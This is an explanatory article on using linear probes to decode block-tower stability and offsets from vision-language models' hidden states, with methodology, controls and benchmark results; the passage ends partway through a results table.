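# Reading physical quantities from inside vision-language models, and the gap between what is decoded and what the model says

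## Block towers as a test, and how a vision-language model answers

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. VLMs include commercial chatbots that accept photographs and smaller open models that researchers can download and inspect. A VLM computes its answer through a long series of intermediate values, so researchers can study how it interprets a picture either by reading its answer or by examining those values. The two methods sometimes give different results, and pictures of block towers have become a convenient way to study the difference.

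Suppose a picture shows three cubes in a stack, with the top one so far to the right that it will fall. A VLM is asked whether the tower is stable and answers "Yes", but a linear probe correctly classifies the tower as unstable from the values the model computed for the same picture. The probe is a simple classifier that has learned from other pictures which patterns of values go with standing towers. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) found this pattern across many pictures, with probes predicting stability far more accurately than the model's written answers did.

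A probe can detect information that never reaches the point where the model forms its answer, or that reaches it but has no effect. Detecting that information therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model knows the tower will fall and fails to say so. A picture can also contain information that no probe detects, and a model whose answers depend on a quantity may still be unable to state it or use it in a different kind of task. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the model turns a picture into a word and what makes a tower stand.

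### From picture to word

The model first divides the picture into a grid of small square patches. A vision encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), then mixes information between the vectors over many layers, so that the vector for a patch on the edge of a red cube also comes to reflect what lies next to it. *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses the open model family Qwen2-VL, whose encoder has about 675 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A connector, often a small network, converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size that the language model needs, called image tokens.

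The question also becomes tokens, one for each word or piece of a word. The picture and text tokens form a single sequence, usually with the picture first. The language model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The layer first uses attention to bring in information from other tokens, then transforms each vector separately.

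Only one of all these vectors yields the first word of the answer. It is the final hidden state at the answer position, the last token of the input. The model multiplies it by a large matrix to get one score *z* for each entry in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(entry *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The software picks the most likely entry, or draws one at random according to these probabilities. It then adds the new word to the end of the row and repeats the procedure. A model that writes out its reasoning first may do this hundreds of times before it gives its verdict.

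Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2025) compared only the vocabulary entries "Yes" and "No", took the likelier one as the model's answer, and found that its free text agreed. Their prompt asked whether the tower would fall, so "Yes" meant unstable, whereas in the 2026 study's prompt "Yes" meant stable. A model biased toward "Yes" would therefore tend to call stable towers unstable in the 2025 study and unstable towers stable in the 2026 study.

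Attention in most language models is causal, meaning that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state of token *i* at layer *l*, h(*i*, *l*), therefore depends only on h(1, *l*−1), …, h(*i*, *l*−1). Each of those states depends only on the states of tokens up to *i* in the layer below it, and the same holds at every layer down to the input. No hidden state at any layer can therefore contain information about a later token.

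So if the picture comes before the question, the image tokens are identical whether the question is about stability or the colour of the floor. Information from the picture can reach the answer position only by attention from the image tokens, either directly or through the question tokens. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues give this order as the reason their probes had access only to visual information. However, an instruction placed before the picture can influence the image tokens, and so can the question in a model that lifts the causal restriction within the prompt.

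### When a stack stands

A stack of rigid blocks stands if, at every joint, the centre of mass of all the blocks above it lies over the area they rest on. If it lies outside that area at any joint, the blocks above that joint tip over the edge.

Now take *n* equal cubes of width *w*, all exactly aligned except the top one, which sits a distance *x* to one side. Measure positions from the axis of the tower. The top *k* blocks consist of one block at *x* and *k* − 1 blocks at zero, all of the same mass, so their common centre of mass is at *x*/*k*. The support beneath them extends to *w*/2 on either side of the axis. The tower therefore stands if

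|*x*|/*k* < *w*/2 for every *k* from 1 to *n*.

The condition is hardest to meet at *k* = 1, the joint under the top block. If it holds there, it holds at every joint, so the tower stands exactly when |*x*| < *w*/2. With cubes 10 cm wide, a top block 4 cm off the axis stays in place, but one 6 cm off falls, even though the combined centre of mass of the top two blocks is then 3 cm off the axis, within the 5 cm limit.

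In the 2026 probing study, a tower's stability depends only on whether the top block's offset exceeds a threshold, not on the tower's height or anything else in the picture. This makes the task clean, but a system can solve it without any physics by using any visible cue to how far the top block sticks out.

Stability is harder to judge when a tower has offsets at several levels. If a second cube sits 0.4*w* to the right of the first and a third sits 0.4*w* to the right of the second, each cube seems stable on the one below it. But the combined centre of mass of the upper two is (0.4*w* + 0.8*w*)/2 = 0.6*w* to the right of the bottom cube's centre. The bottom cube's edge is only 0.5*w* from its centre, so the stack topples. Predicting this requires combining offsets across joints, because no single edge in the picture shows whether the tower will stand.

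Researchers usually get their labels from a simulator or from real blocks, and rarely from the formula. In *Physics Context Builders*, Balazadeh, Ataei and colleagues count a simulated object as stable if it ends less than a set distance from where it started. *ESI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks include stacking everyday objects, lets the simulation settle for 60 steps and then checks that the upper object is still above the lower one, still overlaps it, and leans by less than about 26 degrees. Such rules give the same label for most stacks, but can differ for stacks close to the threshold.

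### People and models on the same towers

Psychologists used block towers in experiments long before researchers showed them to language models. In 2013, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum argued that people predict what a tower will do by running a rough physical simulation in their minds. Towers suit this research because people can judge them at a glance, the right answer can be calculated from physics, and experimenters can control the difficulty by changing how far each block is shifted from the one below. Lerer, Gross and Fergus brought the task into machine learning in 2016 by training neural networks to predict whether a tower would fall. Their photographs of real wooden towers, two to four blocks high, are still used as a test.

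People are not very good at judging whether a block tower is stable. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023) reports an average human accuracy of 65.6% on the photographs, where guessing gives about 50%. On the simulated towers of the 2025 study, people averaged 63%, with a high of 71% for three blocks and 56% for seven. Human accuracy is therefore a low standard for a model, since one that scores 60% comes close to it but still misjudges 40% of the towers.

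The five models in the 2023 paper, which later added Claude 3 (2024), are now of historical interest. They named the background colour of the photographs almost perfectly, but most had trouble listing the colours of the blocks from top to bottom. Only GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with image input, judged stability significantly better than chance (one-sided p = 0.028). Claude 3 Opus came next (p = 0.078).

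The contrast between describing and predicting is sharper in Falling Tower, a dataset that Balazadeh and colleagues built from 4,864 simulated stacks. GPT-4o counted the objects correctly in 99.3% of cases but correctly judged whether the stack would stay up in only 59.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 97.2% and 60.5%. Even these stability scores probably overstate the models' ability. PaliGemma-3B, a small open model from Google, scored exactly 39.1% on stability both before and after training on descriptive questions, which raised its accuracy on those questions to 100%. Identical scores would be expected if the model gave the same answer for every tower. If that is the explanation, a model that always gave the opposite answer would have scored 60.9%, slightly more than either of the large models.

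PaliGemma did better when its training included the stability questions themselves, reaching 87.6% accuracy on simulated towers it had not been trained on. On 20 photographs of 3D-printed stacks, its accuracy was 65.0%, which Balazadeh and colleagues count as successful transfer to the real world. However, 13 of the 20 photographs show stable stacks, so answering "stable" every time would also have given 65.0%.

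They also tried a less direct remedy, in which a small specialised model wrote a physical description of each scene and GPT-4o received it along with the picture. GPT-4o's accuracy on tower stability rose from 59.6% to 85.1%. It could evidently use facts given in words that it had not extracted from the pixels. It is harder to say how much GPT-4o contributed to the improvement, because the specialised model had trained on simulated stacks of the same kind and its description may have nearly stated the answer.

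In their 2025 study, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues looked further into what training on towers achieves. They fine-tuned (further trained) two sizes of Qwen2-VL, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 pictures with the right answers. The towers had two to seven blocks, offset so that about half would fall. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model performed at about chance for every height. Afterwards, models trained on towers of two to four blocks scored between 68% and 83% on new towers of those heights, above the human averages, and kept part of the gain on taller ones.

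The gain did not transfer much to other images or tasks. On the photographs of wooden blocks, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on two to four simulated blocks beat chance only for towers of four. The training also did not help with a related task, in which the model is shown a pyramid of blocks and has to say whether others would fall if the red one were absent. This task seems to involve the same physics with one extra step. Models trained on both tasks at once did well at both, so they could learn both skills, but training on either task alone did not help with the other.

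The experimenters also fine-tuned a model on people's judgments instead of the true answers, although those judgments were correct in only 63.5% of cases. The model still learned to predict real stability. It was slightly less accurate on the simulated towers than the model trained on the true answers but, surprisingly, transferred better to the photographs. It also agreed more with people on the photographs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 against 0.10, where zero means no more agreement than chance. Perhaps people's mistakes pointed the model towards cues that simulated and real towers share, but the study does not settle this.

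If a model answers at chance before fine-tuning and well afterwards, the improvement does not show that it had the relevant information all along. Fine-tuning here changed the vision encoder as well as the language model, so it may have created that information. This is a reason to prefer probes, which leave the model unchanged.

### Numbers, and the models of 2026

Stability is a yes-or-no question, but the offset behind it is a quantity, and a VLM can also be asked for quantities directly. Early scores were low here too. *PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 models on four-option questions about physical subjects from counting and distance to fluids, and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 49.49%. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of plain measurement. It gives the model a short video and one known quantity, such as the width of a car, and asks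 for another, such as the car's speed. The known quantity sets the scale from pixels to metres, which lets the model calculate the other. An answer's score is the share of ten tolerances, from 90% down to 5%, that its relative error falls within, so an answer that is 25% off scores 0.7.

People averaged 55.6 on a scale of 100, ChatGPT-5.1 scored 53.1, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 38.8. Qwen3-VL-8B is an open model from the same family that the 2026 tower study used. Scoring close to people is only a modest achievement, because people estimate by eye and a system with exact pixel positions could in principle do far better.

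Li and colleagues then removed the video. On the subset they used for this test, ChatGPT-5.1 still scored 39.0, down from 56.1, so much of its score had come from general knowledge of how large and fast things tend to be. When they restored the video but multiplied the known quantity by factors between 0.001 and 700, the right answer changed by the same factor and the score fell to 15.4. A plausible number in a model's answer is therefore poor evidence that the model took it from the picture. They conclude that such models guess more than they measure. That is a little strong for ChatGPT-5.1, which scored 17 points higher with the video than without it, but the fall to 15.4 is hard to reconcile with any real calculation of scale.

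These models date from late 2025. Nobody seems to have published scores on still pictures of block towers for the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. The available evidence comes from related tasks and from somewhat older models.

*ViSTR-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used videos of Jenga, in which players pull blocks out of a tower, and asked whether the tower would remain stable after a block was removed. GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode on got 67.5% of the 117 questions right, three more than it would have by always choosing the more common outcome (65.0%). Without reasoning it scored 46.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 42.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 34.2%, the last of which is about what one would get by always choosing the rarer outcome. Scores so far below half suggest a bias in the answers, and may be a poor measure of what the models had picked up from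 the video. The test also differs from the tower task by design, since the experimenters removed questions that could be answered from a single frame.

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tests current models on still pictures. Each picture shows a chain reaction of ramps, dominoes, pendulums and seesaws, and the model has to predict who gets hit. The pictures come in pairs that differ in one small measurement, which changes whether one person gets hit. Unaided, frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were right about that person in at most 75% of cases. Giving the same answer to both pictures would score 50%. The models got both pictures completely right in at most 40% of pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 got both pictures wrong in a pair where a seesaw tips if its counterweight is 1.25 grid squares wide and stays put at 1.5.

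The models' errors do not seem to come mainly from misreading the picture. When the text gave the exact geometry in place of the image, the Claude 5.5 models improved by at most 6 points. When it gave the deciding calculation, frontier models scored between 80% and 92% on the deciding person. Ferrara concludes that the models can use the deciding quantity but do not produce it on their own. However, the hint supplies both the rule and inputs such as arrival speeds, which no still picture shows. Judging a tower with one displaced block requires only comparing *x* with *w*/2, with no hidden speeds or chain of events, so a model could fail at the dominoes and still judge the tower correctly.

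## What a linear probe measures

Linear probes can predict both numbers and yes-or-no labels from a VLM's hidden states, such as how far a tower's top block is off centre and whether the tower is stable. Alain and Bengio introduced the method for image networks in 2016, and two groups studying language developed it independently that year. Most of the debate about what probes show comes from work on language, but the arguments apply equally to pictures of towers.

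### The procedure

Researchers freeze the model's parameters, run it on pictures with known labels, and save the hidden states at every layer. A linear probe takes a single vector per picture, so they average the hidden states over all the image tokens (often hundreds) or over those that cover a certain object, or they use the hidden state of one token. A probe that averages over an object marked in advance is called a privileged probe because it is given the object's location, which the model has to find by itself. An input-matched probe uses only the positions from which the model forms its answer. At the last layer, this is the same vector that produces the model's first word.

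The researchers then divide the pictures into a training set, a validation set and a test set, and fit a separate probe for each layer on the training set. For a yes-or-no label *y* (1 for stable, 0 for unstable) they usually choose logistic regression, which turns the hidden state *h* into a probability of "stable":

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β·*h* + *c*)))

Here β is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and β·*h* is the sum of those numbers multiplied by their weights. The constant *c* shifts the result up or down. Fitting means finding the β and *c* that minimise

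−Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖β‖²

The sum runs over the training pictures and grows whenever the probe gives the correct label a low probability. For a number such as the top-block offset *x*, the usual choice is ridge regression, which predicts x̂ = β·*h* + *c* and minimises

Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

The last term in both formulas penalizes large weights. ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the probe fits the training pictures as closely as it can. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the predictions move towards the average. Researchers try several values of λ and keep the one that does best on the validation set.

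The test set gives the final score. For a yes-or-no label this is usually accuracy, and for a number it is usually

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average offset. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the probe does no better than guessing the average every time. On test pictures R² can even be negative. A high R² can still leave errors that matter. Take cubes 10 cm wide with offsets spread evenly between −10 and 10 cm. An R² of 0.9 leaves a typical error of 1.8 cm. If someone used the predicted offsets to judge stability, and the errors followed a bell curve, about 15% of the towers would end up on the wrong side of the 5 cm limit.

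Plotting the score against the layer shows where in the model the quantity becomes easier or harder to decode.

### Offset and stability are different targets

If only the top block in a tower of cubes of width *w* is displaced, the tower stands when |*x*| < *w*/2, where *x* is the block's horizontal displacement, whether to the left or the right. A linear probe can only compare a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, so it can't determine from *x* alone whether the tower stands.

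Suppose *x* is equally likely to take any value between −*w* and *w*, so half of the towers stand. The rule "stable if *x* is below *w*/2" is wrong only about the quarter of towers whose top block is too far to the left, so it scores 75%. No other single threshold on *x* does better.

Logistic regression on *x* alone does not reach 75%, because it minimises the log loss in the formula above instead of the number of errors. The towers are symmetric, so slopes of equal size and opposite sign give the same loss. Since the loss is convex and has a single lowest point, the best slope is zero. The fitted probe then gives every tower a probability of one half, although *x* completely determines the right answer.

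A linear probe that classifies nearly all such towers correctly must therefore be using something other than the offset itself. The hidden states might contain the distance |*x*|, which needs only one threshold. They might instead contain two numbers that the probe can add together, one that is high when the block sticks out far to the left and one that is high when it sticks out far to the right. The probe could also use a local image cue. Seen from the front, the top block covers the point directly above the tower's axis exactly when |*x*| < *w*/2, so the colour at one spot in the picture could be enough to classify the tower.

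A linear probe can decode the offset without being able to decode stability, and vice versa. If the hidden states contained only the signed offset *x*, the probe would get a perfect R² for the offset but chance accuracy for stability. If they contained only |*x*|, it would decode stability perfectly but get an R² of zero for the signed offset.

In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (2024), Zhan, Zheng and colleagues tested five vision models on questions about pairs of marked regions in photographs, such as whether region B supports region A. They averaged the model's features over each region to get vectors *v*A and *v*B. For symmetric relations, such as lying on the same plane, they trained a linear classifier on |*v*A − *v*B|, which is the same whichever region comes first. For support, they kept the signs and used *v*A − *v*B, because the order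 matters when a table supports a book.

The study trained its probe for support on 400 photographs of indoor scenes, chose the layer and the penalty on validation pictures, and tested on 654 others. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe ranks a random pair of objects with the relation above a random pair without it. It ranged from 84.1% for VQGAN to 92.8% for DINOv2, against 50% for guessing, so support was decodable from all five models. However, someone had already outlined both objects for the probe. Supporting objects also tend to be below the things they support, so some of the score may come from position in the picture. None of the five models was a chatbot, so the study could not compare the probe's results with written answers.

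### Thousands of dimensions and hundreds of pictures

A hidden state in a VLM of moderate size often has around 4,000 numbers. With 400 training pictures, fitting a linear probe perfectly means solving 400 equations with 4,001 unknowns, one for each weight and one for the constant. Unless the pictures' hidden states are linearly dependent, these equations have infinitely many solutions, whatever the labels are. The probe could fit random labels just as perfectly as the true ones, so its accuracy on the training pictures is not evidence that the hidden states encode the labelled quantity.

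Testing on new pictures reveals this kind of memorisation, because weights that fit coin flips on one set of pictures do no better than chance on another. An accuracy of 80% on 100 test pictures still has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 73% or 87%. Choosing the best of many layers by test score also biases that score upward. If 36 layers contained nothing useful and their scores on 100 pictures varied independently, the best score would still average about 60%. Zhan and colleagues avoided this bias by using validation pictures to choose the layer.

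Held-out testing also fails if the test pictures are near-copies of training pictures. To avoid this in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) kept all four related clips of each scene in the same set for one dataset. For the other, they kept each pair of similar videos together and checked that no source event appeared in more than one set. For simulated towers, the equivalent would be to keep all pictures of the same tower in one set, such as pictures that differ only in lighting.

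A shortcut that holds throughout a dataset is harder to detect. If every unstable tower in a dataset had a slightly darker floor, a probe could reach 100% accuracy on new pictures from that dataset without any information about the blocks. Testing on more pictures from the same source would make the accuracy estimate more precise but would not reveal the shortcut.

### In the picture, or easy to read

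A picture of a tower already contains the information needed to judge its stability, since a good enough system could work it out from the pixels. It is therefore not obvious what it adds to find the same information in the hidden states. A theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes the difficulty precise:

I(*f*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*)

The mutual information I(*X*; *Y*) is the amount by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. If *X* is the picture and *Y* is the tower's stability, no function *f* can make *f*(*X*) more informative about *Y* than the picture is. The model's weights contain general knowledge from training about how pictures relate to scenes, but they are the same for every picture, so they cannot supply a fact about this particular tower that the picture lacks.

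*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) turns this into an objection to probing. In BERT, an early language model, different sentences practically never produce the same vectors. In principle, one can therefore recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would succeed for that reason alone, and we would learn something about language from its success but nothing about BERT. Likewise, as long as different pictures of towers produce different hidden states, a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the picture and judge the tower on its own.

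"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" also argues against the usual preference for simple probes. A probe's score sets only a lower limit on the mutual information between a representation and the property being probed, so anyone who wants to measure it should use the most accurate probe available. The paper's experiments compared BERT with fixed word vectors, which ignore the rest of the sentence. BERT gave a higher estimate of the information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In some languages its estimate was lower, which is impossible for the true values and which the paper attributes to imperfect probes and limited data. The paper concludes that researchers should instead study how easy information is to extract, but it doesn't offer a way to measure this.

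Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide one. They start from a family V of permitted predictors, such as all logistic regressions, and define the usable information as

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y*|*X*)

H_V(*Y*|*X*) is the lowest average value of −log p(*y*) that any predictor in the set V can achieve when it has *X*, where p(*y*) is the probability it gives to the correct answer. H_V(*Y*) is the lowest average without *X*. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y*|*X*) is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing *X* can increase the difference. For example, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original text, but a reader who cannot decrypt it can use that information only after someone else decrypts it.

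In the tower example, if V is the family of logistic regressions, the usable information about stability in *x* is zero, because the best of them ignores *x*. For |*x*| it is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A network that computes |*x*| from *x* adds no information about the tower, but it makes the information about stability usable by a linear probe. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a hidden state may contain a quantity in such a nonlinear form that the total information is high and the usable information is low. A failed linear probe therefore does not show that the information is absent.

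For linear regression with errors of fixed spread, Xu and colleagues show that the usable information equals the best achievable R² multiplied by the variance of the quantity. They also prove that the error in estimating it from *n* examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving the error takes about four times as many pictures. Their limit on the error depends on the size of the weights and hidden states, but not directly on the number of dimensions. This helps explain why a probe with thousands of weights can work if a penalty keeps those weights small.

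Linear predictors are a good choice of V for the final hidden state at the answer position. The model multiplies that vector by fixed weights, so its own choice between "Yes" and "No" is a linear classification, and a linear probe shows how well the model could have done with better weights in that step. The case is weaker in earlier layers, because later layers can combine the hidden state's values in nonlinear ways and may use information that a linear probe misses. A high probe score also does not show that the model uses the information; testing that requires an intervention.

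### Controls

Even a linear probe can, to some extent, learn a task by itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories. For a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on new sentences in the control task only by identifying each word and remembering its random category. They define selectivity as the part-of-speech accuracy minus the control accuracy.

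A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP could therefore have reached its real-task score largely by memorising words. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, did not reliably raise selectivity.

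Pimentel and colleagues criticise selectivity because the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table. Preferring selective probes therefore means preferring probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves memorising words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a more practical problem. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random word labels, although other tests suggested that the probe itself contributed little. Evidently, the random labels were easy to learn because the hidden states made the words easy to identify. A high control score can therefore come from the model as well as from the probe.

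A control task for towers needs a feature that recurs across pictures, as words recur across sentences. One could, for example, give each combination of block colours a random "stable" or "unstable" label. A control is most useful when it tests a specific alternative explanation for a probe's success. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the true labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position cannot explain all of their success. If tall towers fell more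 often in a dataset, shuffling labels among towers of equal height would similarly test whether height alone explained a probe's success.

Shuffling labels across all pictures is a much weaker test than a control task. It leaves no rule to learn, so any probe, however powerful, should fall to chance on test pictures. If it doesn't, the experiment has a flaw, such as test pictures leaking into the training set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs, but omits the condition that the same word always gets the same label. Without that condition, selectivity is accuracy minus chance and no longer measures how much a probe can memorise.

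*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a similar control for numeric targets. It shuffles the target values ten times, trains control probes on the shuffled values, and reports the percentage by which the real probe's error is lower than the control probes' average error. If the error is squared error and the control probes learn to predict the mean, this measure is nearly the same as R². If the control probes overfit, they do worse than predicting the mean, which makes the real probe look better than its R² would suggest.

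Other controls change the probe's input. For towers, the most important control is training the same probe on raw pixels. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2026) used simulated tower pictures of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 numbers each, and they suspect that a few of these pixels are enough to predict stability. If a linear probe does as well on the pixels as on the hidden states, the model has not made stability any easier to read, though it may have preserved the information. If the pixel probe does worse, the difference is evidence that the model's processing helped, provided that both probes had a well-chosen penalty and enough data.

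Probing an untrained network with the same structure and random weights tests whether training was needed to make a quantity linearly readable. Random weights still mix and transform the input nonlinearly, which can make a quantity linearly readable by accident. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe on a version of ELMo whose context layers had never been trained scored 96.3% on parts of speech, against 96.6% for the second layer of the trained model. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained version relied more on recognising individual words.

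Removing the image, or replacing it with a blank one, tests whether the information comes from the picture. The probe's accuracy should then fall to chance. If it still predicts stability, the prompt must differ between stable and unstable towers, or the experimenters made a mistake preparing the data.

None of these controls rules out that the probe reads a shortcut, a feature other than stability that the model has learned to extract and that correlates with it. It can help to test the probe on another dataset without refitting it, such as testing a probe trained on simulated towers on photographs of wooden ones or on towers with blocks displaced at several levels. If its accuracy holds, the cue it uses must be present in both datasets, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of the simulation. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the probe may have relied on a shortcut, or the model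 may represent stability in photographs along a different direction, which a new probe trained on photographs could find.

### How much depends on the probe

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, because a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn a task as well as on the representations it is given. The video study by Punzo and colleagues shows how much the probe's ability can affect the results. They tested six video models of three kinds. The V-JEPA models learn to predict vectors that represent missing parts of a video, the VideoMAE models learn to fill in missing pixels, and LTX-Video generates videos by removing noise.

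One of their two tests was Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), in which two videos look almost the same but only one is physically plausible. A pair counts as correct only if the probe is right about both videos. Independent guesses would achieve this in 25% of pairs, and a probe that gives both videos the same answer never would. The linear probe and the MLP received the average of all the model's vectors for a video. The third probe, an attentive probe, received all the vectors separately and had attention layers of its own. The percentages of correct pairs, at the best of four depths in each model, were:

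| Model | Linear | MLP | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |

For the V-JEPA family, the score rises from 43–48% with a linear probe to 72–88% with an MLP. Punzo and colleagues describe the attentive scores as above 93%, though V-JEPA 2.1 falls just short of that. The step from the linear probe to the MLP is the easiest to interpret, because both receive the same averaged vector. That vector must already contain much of the information, in a form that a linear probe cannot use. The attentive probe receives more input and can itself compare moments in the video, so its higher scores could come from either difference.

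Punzo and colleagues retrained the attentive probe with shuffled labels, and its score fell to between 9% and 17% of pairs. They conclude that the probe's success does not come from its capacity alone. The result is evidence against leakage, but any probe, whatever its capacity, would fail on new videos after training on shuffled labels. The control also cannot show whether the video model already computed plausibility or only preserved enough information about the video for the probe to compute it. Training the same probe on an untrained video model would be a better test of whether the video model computed it.

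The tests of movement are more convincing. Replacing each video with a single repeated frame lowered the MLP's score on MVP by 58 to 87 points, and for V-JEPA the score fell to zero. Shuffling the frames lowered it by 25 to 48 points. Most of what the MLP decoded therefore came from change over time rather than from the look of any one frame. These tests can't be run on a still picture of a tower, so the pixel control matters more there.

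More powerful probes did not always help. In IntPhys2, the other test, each scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and the probe has to rate both possible clips above both impossible ones. A random ranking would succeed in one scene out of six. VideoMAE's success rate rose from 31.4% with the linear probe to 73.9% with the attentive one, but LTX-Video's stayed at about 49%. The probes trained on only 604 clips, compared with 5,930 videos in MVP, which puts a probe with many parameters at a disadvantage. The test set had only 51 scenes, and the results for V-JEPA 2 with the attentive probe had a standard deviation of almost 12 points across training runs.

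The choice of probe can change which model seems to contain the most information. When probed for physical plausibility on MVP, LTX-Video scores highest of the six models with a linear probe, slightly above every V-JEPA model, but lowest with an attentive probe, 9.5 to 12 points below the V-JEPA models.

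## The tower experiment: stability and offset decoded at every layer

The tower probes come from a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, in which Schulze Buschoff and colleagues mainly asked whether a VLM learns more about physics by trial and error than by copying correct answers. Some psychologists hold that children learn about objects by handling them, and the researchers expected trial and error to help models similarly. They added probes because a model might pick up the relevant quantities and still fail to turn them into a correct answer. They predicted that stability and top-block offset would be easier to decode in the later layers of models that had learned by trial and error.

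### Tasks, rewards and training

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues made two sets of pictures in ThreeDWorld, a physics simulator that also renders images. The top-block pictures show towers of two to four cubes in random colours, all aligned except the top one, which is shifted left or right. The side-block pictures show a tower of one to three cubes with another cube on the floor beside it. The camera angle and cube size stay the same, so a given distance in the picture always corresponds to the same distance in the scene.

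In the stability task, the model receives a top-block picture and answers "Yes" if the tower is stable and "No" if it isn't. The x-only task uses both sets of pictures, and the model gives a whole number between −600 and 600 that moves the misplaced cube left or right, with the aim of centring it. The x-y task uses only side-block pictures and requires a second number to lift the cube onto the tower.

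In the stability task, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and one that the software cannot read −1. The rewards for moving a cube depend on *d*, its final distance from the ideal position:

- 20 exp(−*d*²) if the resulting tower stands
- 2 exp(−*d*²) − 2 if it doesn't
- −5 if the answer is unreadable

The x-y task adds separate penalties for putting the cube inside the tower or under the floor. A perfect move earns 20, and a readable answer that leaves the tower unstable earns between −2 and 0.

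The main model was Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The researchers froze its weights and trained small additions to them, called adapters, in every layer. An adapter changes a weight matrix *W* to *W* + *M*₁*M*₂. Because *M*₁ has only 16 columns and *M*₂ only 16 rows, training adjusts far fewer numbers than *W* contains.

For trial and error they used Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to the same picture, and the software computes a reward *r*ᵢ for each and compares it with the others:

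Aᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Training then makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. The alternative was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which gives the model the correct answer to each picture and makes that answer more likely. Each model trained on one task for 10,000 steps.

During GRPO training, the model makes one move per picture, never sees the resulting tower, and receives only the reward as feedback. This interaction is fairly limited, and the researchers acknowledge that longer sequences of moves might teach the model more.

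### How the trained models answered

The table shows the average rewards of Qwen3-VL-8B after training, with a row for each trained model and a column for each task in the test. The maximum reward is 1 for the stability task and 20 for the others.

| Training task | Method | Test: stability | Test: x-only, top block | Test: x-only, side block | Test: x-y, side block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | GRPO | 0.943 | 10.626 | −0.373 | −0.723 |
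| Stability | SFT | 0.969 | 12.170 | −0.373 | −0.759 |
| x-only, top block | GRPO | 0.788 | 19.999 | −0.152 | −0.535 |
| x-only, top block | SFT | 0.624 | 20 | −0.256 | −0.582 |
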